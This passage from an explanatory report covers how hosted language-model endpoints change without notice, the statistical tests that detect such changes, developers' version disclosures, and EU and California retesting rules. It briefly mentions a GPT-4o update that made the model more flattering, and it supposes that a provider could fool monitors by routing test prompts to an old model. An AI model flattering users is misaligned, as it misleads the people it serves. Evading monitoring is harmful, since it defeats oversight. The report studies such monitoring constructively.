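With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantized a model (stored its weights less precisely to save money) or added a hidden watermark to its text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. The test still worked when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because training on one subject had slightly changed the model's answers on another. A tester therefore doesn't need to guess what the developer was trying to change.

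Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether hosting companies serve the weights that developers publish. In summer 2024 they tested four of Meta's open-weight Llama models across 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta published. Perplexity ran four of the eleven, Amazon three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each, while every endpoint at the other four companies passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded one of those four, Together AI. Some differences were large. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

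These results show differences from a published model rather than changes over time, but the same test can compare one service on two dates. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but repeating it every hour would be expensive.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by asking for a single token. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely next tokens. Their method sends the prompt "x" several times on each date, averages the log probability of each token and calculates

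S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here aᵢ is token i's average log probability on the first date, bᵢ is its average on the second, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared. Services usually list only the top 5 to 20 tokens. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest log probability listed in that response.

Suppose a tester sends four requests on Monday and four on Tuesday, and gets these averages:

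| Next token | Monday | Tuesday | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "Hi" | −1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| "X" | −2.60 | −2.55 | 0.05 |

S is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.10. Suppose also that the two days' values don't overlap for any of the three tokens, so that every Monday value for "Hello", for example, is higher than every Tuesday value. To see whether an S of 0.10 is surprising, we can compare it with the S from each of the 70 ways to divide the eight requests into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the days swapped give an S that large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

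Eight requests are enough here because each response includes precise probabilities. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61% to 55%. A tester who saw only the chosen word would need roughly 1,100 requests on each day for an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open-weight model and makes 58 altered copies, using fine-tuning, random noise and the deletion of weights. The changes range from barely detectable to drastic. They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. A method's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged copy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

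Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 overall, against 0.67 for Model Equality Testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning and could reliably detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing could only detect the deletion of half the weights. A more traditional approach, asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing the marks, scored 0.88. Its margin of error overlaps with that of log-probability tracking, so it is uncertain which of the two is more accurate, but log-probability tracking is clearly cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending each prompt once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 for log-probability tracking, $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra questions.

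All of the methods had trouble with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. One LoRA step changed the smallest model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Most services don't return log probabilities. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, only 164 (23%) did. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Border Input Tracking, which needs only the text of the answer.

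A border input is a prompt on which the two likeliest next tokens are almost exactly tied. A model gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the leader is ahead by d, then at temperature T its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the scores are tied, d is 0 and each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small update puts one token ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only from 50% to 50.2%, a change that would take a very large number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, dividing by the temperature magnifies the gap so much that the probability rises to 99.995% and the other token almost never appears.

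The same division makes most other prompts useless. If one token is ahead by 2, it appears every time at low temperature, both before and after a small update. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for a prompt with one clear winner, whereas for a tied prompt it grows without limit after almost any change to the weights.

Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic can change which of two close tokens scores higher. To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check.

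Five prompts are much safer than one. If a prompt produces a 50–50 tie between two tokens, three requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

On a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models, this method scored 0.90 overall and 0.87 on a single step of fine-tuning, and cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also needed only text, an adjusted version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

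| Method | What the service must provide | Prompts in each check | TinyChange score | Hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra questions | Text | 100 | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border Input Tracking | Text, at a temperature near zero | 5, three times each | 0.90 (larger version) | $2.20 |

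The same research group designed the benchmark and the two best-performing methods. TinyChange also uses small models with simulated server traffic, so its scores may not carry over exactly to large commercial systems.

### What four months of hourly checks found

A test with a 5% false alarm rate that runs every hour produces about 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint, which is too many for continuous monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule when they monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies in the second half of 2025. They compared each day's 24 hourly responses with the next day's and reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

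An S of 1 is a large shift, in which the listed tokens' typical probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is ten times the difference in the worked example. The field study was therefore far less sensitive than the laboratory version of the method and would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning.

It found 37 likely changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, where one endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year. That is about one change every 14 months per endpoint.

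| Company | Changes per endpoint-year | Likely changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

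OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, which serve models they developed themselves, had one change between them in 9.8 endpoint-years. The other seven companies, which mostly rent out models developed by others, had 36 changes in 33 endpoint-years, about ten times the rate. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. If its endpoints had changed at the overall average rate, the chance of that would have been only about 0.3%, though the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

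Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. A company that hosts such a model can compress its weights, replace the software that runs it or move it to other chips, all while keeping the same name on the price list. Customers who need a model that never changes can download the weights and run the model themselves, which they can't do with GPT or Claude.

When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

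### The 2026 follow-up

In one part of the follow-up with border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues tried 2,000 prompts on each of 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 companies, and found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints. The share rose to 78% when they included models that had to write out some reasoning first. This shows how widely the method could work but doesn't measure how often those services change.

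The researchers looked for changes in a separate set of 53 endpoints, which they checked once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a shift that lasted at least four days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, though with so few events the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 5. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.86 because the method, endpoints and threshold were all different.

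One of the eight has a clear explanation. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026. Customers who had asked for an exact version by name got a different model with twice as many weights. The update wasn't silent, since Together had published it with a date, but customers who didn't read the changelog could easily have missed it. Two more affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. The researchers suspect that those companies also switched to a newer model, because Together had redirected the same name to DeepSeek-V3.1 around that time.

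Another monitoring project found a similar gap between a developer and a host. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sampled short answers from several companies' versions of one model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the monitor registered no changes in the version served by Moonshot, the model's developer, but registered a change at nearly every check of DeepInfra's version. DeepInfra was probably sending requests to varied hardware or software, which kept the monitor from finding a stable baseline, rather than deliberately updating the model that often.

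### Do fixed snapshots change constantly?

Some researchers argue that even dated snapshots are not fixed. The most detailed evidence comes from *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), which used the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attached to some API responses to identify the server configuration behind them. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names and recorded 69,600 fingerprints. The four dated snapshots each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a snapshot's responses. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a dated name does not identify one consistent configuration.

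A new code indicates a new configuration, but it doesn't mean that the answers have changed. OpenAI has never published exactly what the code covers, and the code may differ when two servers run the same weights on slightly different software. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change in its output. In two months of 2026, the same snapshot returned 129 different codes. The periods don't overlap, so this isn't a direct check, but the two findings are easy to reconcile. If OpenAI spreads requests over the same hundred or so configurations every day, individual answers will vary a little while their overall distribution stays the same.

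At OpenAI, at least, there is good evidence that the machinery serving fixed snapshots changes constantly, but little evidence that the snapshots' behaviour does. The evidence for changes in behaviour is stronger for open-weight models on rented servers, where a large shift about once a year seems typical and some companies make them more often, though "constantly" is an exaggeration even there. The GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI sells directly showed no change, but one of the two changes at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, affected a GPT-4o endpoint. A customer who wants stability therefore has to consider which company is serving the model, as well as the model's name.

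### What these tests can miss or misread

A detected change may be harmless. At Chutes, the tokens in the output changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the company had probably changed only how the tokens appear as text. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor detected a change in Kimi K2 at Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The model's weights were the same, though such a switch could still break a customer's software.

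In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by asking each to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, 250 times in all, and comparing how often it picked each option with a stored record. The test distinguished all 16 models in the experiment from one another. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models whose costs they reported. But the test also often rejected the right model after minor changes to its settings, such as adding a neutral system prompt. Claude still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, but GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger ones, such as a new persona or a long introductory text. A customer therefore couldn't tell a new system prompt from a different model using the test result alone.

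Some important changes might not be detected. A one-token test checks only the start of an answer, so it could miss a change that makes answers shorter or makes the model stop earlier on long tasks. Hourly requests are also too infrequent to detect rare faults reliably. When Anthropic's router began misdirecting 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, a monitor like this would have reached the wrong server about once every five days, too seldom to noticeably change a daily average.

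Monitoring can also miss gradual change. Chauvin and colleagues' field study compared each day with the next, so a developer could change a model substantially in small steps without any step crossing the threshold. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same baseline until they detect a change and by adding up the evidence from successive checks. In a trial with a model of their own, they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They couldn't detect the change from the first check afterwards, but they could from the accumulated evidence after 18 checks.

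A company could also avoid detection on purpose by recognising an hourly request containing only the letter "x", which is easy to spot, and sending it to an old version kept for that purpose. There is no evidence that any company has done so. Companies can also make monitoring harder unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. This requirement makes a one-token test more expensive. On Amazon's service, the reasoning of two open-weight models is hidden, so a tester can't see the first token they produce.

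Statistical monitoring is mostly impractical for consumer chatbots. People who use ChatGPT in a browser can't set the temperature or request log probabilities. A tester could still collect hundreds of answers by hand or with a script, but Miao and colleagues' results suggest that changes in the system layer could trigger an alarm even if the model stayed the same. Monitoring has produced its most reassuring results for developers' own APIs, but the best-documented rapid changes happened in products that these monitors don't cover. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025 reached people through ChatGPT, and Cursor retrained Composer every few hours for users of its own editor.

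## What developers disclose about versions and changes

Outside tests can detect that a service has changed, but the developer already knows what it changed and could tell people. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much developers disclose. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosting companies.

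The Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. One researcher answered them from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score the companies independently.

### From a safety report to the model in use

Abraham and Bucknall examine whether a customer can verify that the model answering her is the one tested in a published safety evaluation. For this to be possible, the evaluation has to name a fixed snapshot, and the customer has to be able to request that snapshot and confirm that it is the one answering her.

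| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| Changelog entries on how existing models' behaviour changed | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
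| A list of which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot | 1 of 9 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way for outsiders to verify that the evaluated model is the one in service | 0 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies publish many safety results but leave out the information that would connect those results to a particular model in service.

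The zeros are the most reliable figures, because the researchers searched archived pages and technical documentation for counterexamples before accepting them. The other figures depend more on one person's judgement. In a similar exercise, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored every item and initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgements, about 11%. At that rate, a second scorer would have disputed nearly 30 of the Scorecard's roughly 260 answers about the nine developers.

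The zero for outside verification also reflects a strict standard. Anthropic stated in its system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had evaluated the final released snapshot, and the API name claude-opus-4-7 refers to one fixed snapshot. A customer who trusts Anthropic can match most of the report to the model she uses. For some tests of dangerous capabilities, however, Anthropic reported the highest result from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for verification because the customer has only the company's word that the same weights, instructions and filters are in service.

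The total scores are less informative. The average was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI earned the most points (23), while Cohere earned the highest percentage of the points available to it because it has no consumer chatbot and so faced fewer questions. Questions about notice periods and how long models stay available are worth up to nine points, while outside verification is worth one. DeepSeek and Mistral each earned 15 points, none of them for safety evaluations. Meta came last with 8 points, but four of those were for safety evaluations, and its API was partly closed to outsiders during the study.

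Wan and colleagues' index gives a more favourable picture of version practices. It scored 13 developers in 2025 on 100 questions, on topics from training data to whistleblower protection. The developers averaged 41 overall, but 69% on the questions about how they release and update models. All 13 had a change log, and seven had a published protocol for versioning and retiring models. The index gives credit for having any change log, while the Scorecard also assesses what the log contains.

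The index and the Scorecard also rank companies very differently. AI21 scored 66 out of 100 on the index but only 34% on the Scorecard, while OpenAI scored 35 on the index and 62% on the Scorecard. A company can be open about how it built a model and say little about how the model changes later. It can also become less open. In 2024, Amazon told the index's researchers that it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. A year later, it told the researchers that it doesn't publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models.

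Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of hidden changes. Hourly monitoring detected no large changes at OpenAI's own API endpoints in the second half of 2025, although no outsider could have linked those endpoints to a safety report.

### Trying to check a safety score for GPT-5

OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 is among the most detailed safety reports in the sample. An auditor might want to check the rate it reports for how often the model avoided unsafe answers in a given category.

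She finds separate scores for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI can update the models behind these names, so she looks for a fixed version in the API and finds gpt-5-2025-08-07. It is dated the day GPT-5 launched, so it is a reasonable guess for one of the two, but OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced which score.

She tests the snapshot anyway and gets a worse result than OpenAI reported. OpenAI may have evaluated different weights, or the same weights with a different system prompt or filter. Her questions may also be harder than OpenAI's. She could rule out the last explanation with the original test, but of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM had released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation.

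OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so a reader can't tell which revision applied to the system that OpenAI tested. Abraham and Bucknall found the same at all nine developers and count it as a broken link between policy and system. It is probably minor, because these policies mainly set rules for users, and one set of rules can reasonably cover every model.

A researcher who uses ChatGPT to check a published safety score can't tell which snapshot is answering, because OpenAI doesn't disclose it. Even if she finds no evidence that the score was wrong, she can't confirm it. Her test also can't show whether the model has become less safe since the evaluation. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by naming the snapshot it evaluated in the system card.

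### Eleven models called deepseek-chat

DeepSeek documented its updates to deepseek-chat, but customers who used that name had no control over which model they got. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten releases under the name, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025, with gaps of one week to nearly five months. Some updates were modest, and others replaced the model entirely. In September 2024, DeepSeek merged its chat model with a separate coding model, and from August 2025 the name referred to the "non-thinking" mode of a model that also had a "thinking" mode.

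DeepSeek gave each of these updates a version and a date, so none was silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. The entries vary in detail. In March 2025, DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, had risen from 39.6 to 59.4. The entry for the move to V3, three months earlier, links to an announcement but includes no test results. DeepSeek did not report a safety result or a lower test score in any of the ten entries.

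Software that requested deepseek-chat throughout would have used ten models without any change to its code. Researchers who report results for "deepseek-chat" need to give the exact date of their tests, because the name covered three models in September 2025 alone. If they know which model they tested, they can often still repeat the work, because DeepSeek has released the weights of many of these versions.

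In April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name to an eleventh model, V4 Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. The replacement name, deepseek-v4-flash, looks more specific but was no more stable. On 31 July, DeepSeek switched it to a version with new post-training. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. All nine developers earned a point for including versions or dates in their model names, but customers who requested deepseek-v4-flash could still get V4.1.

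DeepSeek has improved on another point since the Scorecard. When it upgraded V4.1 Flash to version 1017 on 17 October, it announced that its website and app had moved to the same version. None of the seven companies with chatbots disclosed this when Abraham and Bucknall scored them.

### Disclosures that already work

Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents. Changing even one weight would produce a different code, so Replicate can't reuse an old code for a new model, as DeepSeek did with the name deepseek-chat. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the code with her results can request the same version later, though she still has to trust Replicate to run that version.

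Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, this is a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision, and neither do the other five hosts. A customer who gets different answers from Together AI and Groq can't tell whether precision is the reason.

The Scorecard includes four extra questions for hosts. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, so the totals hardly distinguish them. The totals also don't capture everything that matters to customers. Together AI, for example, scored three despite having redirected one Mistral model's name to a larger model.

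Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes an API request that takes an alias and returns the model ID behind it, so a program can record the exact version each time it runs. This was useful because Anthropic used to move aliases to new snapshots, typically within a week of release. The company described this practice in its *Models overview*, where it advised customers to use fixed versions in finished products.

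Newer Claude model names each refer to one fixed version, but people still mistake them for aliases. Abraham and Bucknall use claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage, although they describe the newer names correctly elsewhere. Anthropic calls this mistake "a common misconception".

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that developers could provide the missing links and choose not to. This is convincing for snapshot names and numerical precision, which take almost no effort to publish, but less so for full verification of a closed model. The developer would have to prove which weights are running on its servers without releasing them, and Replicate's hashes don't solve that problem.

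### Limits on outside testing

If developers don't provide proof, outsiders can run their own tests, but contracts may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere, which did well on the Scorecard, bans use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against competing products, which a company could interpret as covering benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith.

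That has some precedent. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to news reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, unlike an academic auditor. Researchers have tested OpenAI's and xAI's services for months and published the results. "Six of nine" is therefore better read as the number of companies that might object to independent tests than as the number that forbid them.

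Technical restrictions may matter more. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its API. Earlier versions accept only the default value for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic describes the change as removing settings that no longer apply to current models, and advises customers to use prompts instead. But Border Input Tracking, the cheapest method of detecting changes from text alone, needs a temperature close to zero, so it can't be used on the newest Claude models.

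### When old versions disappear

A labelled snapshot is useful for comparison only while people can run it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and its recent notices have been within a few days of that minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on the Claude API on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. The two oldest models that Anthropic still lists as available, an Opus and a Haiku, date from October and November 2025. The October model has no retirement date yet.

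Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error. Software that still depends on the model breaks, but customers know immediately that they have to choose a replacement, and they can test it before switching. DeepSeek redirects requests to a different model, so the software keeps running, but customers may not notice the change unless they read the change log.

Cloud hosts set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available on a host after its developer retires it. Amazon listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, and one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere did. These copies are imperfect substitutes, because a host may use different filters or numerical precision. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default.

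Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for comparison. In November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model.

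The promise preserves Anthropic's ability to return to an old model, but it doesn't give anyone else access. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised it for going beyond anything he had seen from other developers and called for a practical way to keep old models accessible. The obstacle is the expense of running them. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

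Continuous training would multiply the number of model versions. If Cursor ran its five-hour cycle without pause, it would produce about 1,750 checkpoints of Composer a year. At a terabyte each, they would fill 1.75 petabytes, or far less if Cursor saved only the differences between them. A large company could afford to store them all but couldn't keep them all running, so it would have to decide which ones outsiders could still test.

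## Rules for when a changed model must be tested again

Several laws and company policies require a new assessment or safety report when a model is "new" or "substantially modified". This works well enough for a model that changes once a year. But suppose a developer retrains a model every day, and each version answers one question in a thousand differently from the last. No version would count as substantially modified compared with the previous day's. Some version eventually would if compared with the last fully tested one, but someone has to choose the threshold and keep measuring, and current rules mostly leave that to the developer.

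### The EU's lifecycle rule

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The provider of a high-risk system has to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The definition at least lets people compare a change with a written plan, but as of December 2026 the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

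The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break them. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate those models and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

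The EU AI Act doesn't specify when an updated model becomes a new one. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run. According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider does to the model after that run, before or after release, is "part of the same model's lifecycle, never a new model". For example, if OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol from the same base, they are one model in EU law, even though OpenAI sold them under two names.

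*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) is less definite. It advises both providers and companies that build on their models to consider whether a change is large enough to create a new model. Orrick's reading is more convincing, because the Commission wrote its test for new models with downstream modifiers in mind, meaning companies that change another provider's model.

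A downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

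The legal effect of continuous training depends on who trained the base model. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second company trains it further with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40% of the original compute, the second company becomes a provider. The original developer could use even ten times as much compute on further training and would still have the same model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which makes Cursor a downstream modifier. If Cursor had pre-trained its own base, none of its later checkpoints could have counted as a new model.

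The one-third test is also hard to apply to a modifier that makes many small updates. If each five-hour cycle used 0.01% of the original compute, no single cycle would come near the threshold, but together they would pass it after 3,334 cycles, or just under two years. The outcome therefore depends on whether a regulator counts the updates as one long modification or thousands of short ones.

Under the lifecycle rule, a provider can't escape its duties by presenting a major change as a minor update, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk continues for as long as the model is in use. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, and a drawback of the rule is that later versions trained from the same base would seem to get the same extension.

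### Updating a safety report under the Code of Practice

If later versions are all one model, the practical question is when to test it again. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, contains the most detailed official rules on this. The code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

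A company that follows the Code writes a safety report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risk is acceptable. It has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Code's examples include serious incidents and material changes in capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before users get the change. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a date or an amount of training.

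These rules cover more than changes to the weights, so giving a model access to a web browser could require a new report even if nobody retrained it. But "materially" has the same weakness as "substantially", because a company can make a hundred small updates and sincerely believe that none of them undermined its explanation.

The Code partly closes this gap with a deadline. For its most capable models on the market, a company has to send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if the model remains at least as safe as comparable models already assessed, or if a more capable one is due within a month. Unlike the other triggers, a deadline doesn't rely on anyone noticing a change. In six months, though, Cursor's loop would produce about 875 checkpoints if it ran without a break.

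### California lets developers draw the line

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one, but it doesn't define "substantially modified". The National Law Review confirms that this duty is already in effect. A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.

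The law leaves the definition to these large developers. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer must then follow its framework, and can face civil penalties if it doesn't or if it makes materially false statements about its compliance. This prevents a company from quietly changing its standard to suit a particular release, but the company can still set a very lenient standard from the start.

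Starting by 1 January 2027, California will review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year. The statute does not list "substantially modified" for review, so companies could continue to set the standard for updates even if the state changes which companies the law covers.

The law adds up small training runs only for its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that began at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would pass the threshold after about a hundred updates of 10²³ each. After that, the developer again decides which updates are substantial.

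SB 53 also requires large developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Each report summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of frontier models. The reports are due whether or not a model counts as new, but they are confidential and don't cover updates to public products.

### What makes a developer test again

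Developers were writing their own rules for retesting models before either law took effect. Early versions relied on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Later versions rely more on judgements about capability.

| Company | Earlier trigger for tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | February 2026: a company-wide risk report every three to six months, with a further public discussion for a significantly more capable model |
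| OpenAI | December 2023: every doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: first outside release, then any version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

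Moving away from compute as a trigger made sense, because a better training method can make a model much more capable with little extra compute, and a large training run can produce a disappointing model. But a capability trigger is somewhat circular, because the developer has to test a model to find out whether it needs full testing. Inexpensive automated tests can serve as the first check if they cover the ability that changed.

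Anthropic's and Google's earlier rules also counted months of fine-tuning, which suited gradual change well. The company would have tested the model after enough months had passed, even if no single update had looked important. Anthropic's regular risk reports keep this advantage. OpenAI's and Google's later triggers depend more on somebody noticing that an update matters.

None of these rules would have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more agreeable and flattering. The frameworks cover severe dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and the update did not bring the model noticeably closer to enabling either.

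Outside evaluators have also tried assessments that don't depend on releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed companies instead of individual models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

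### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

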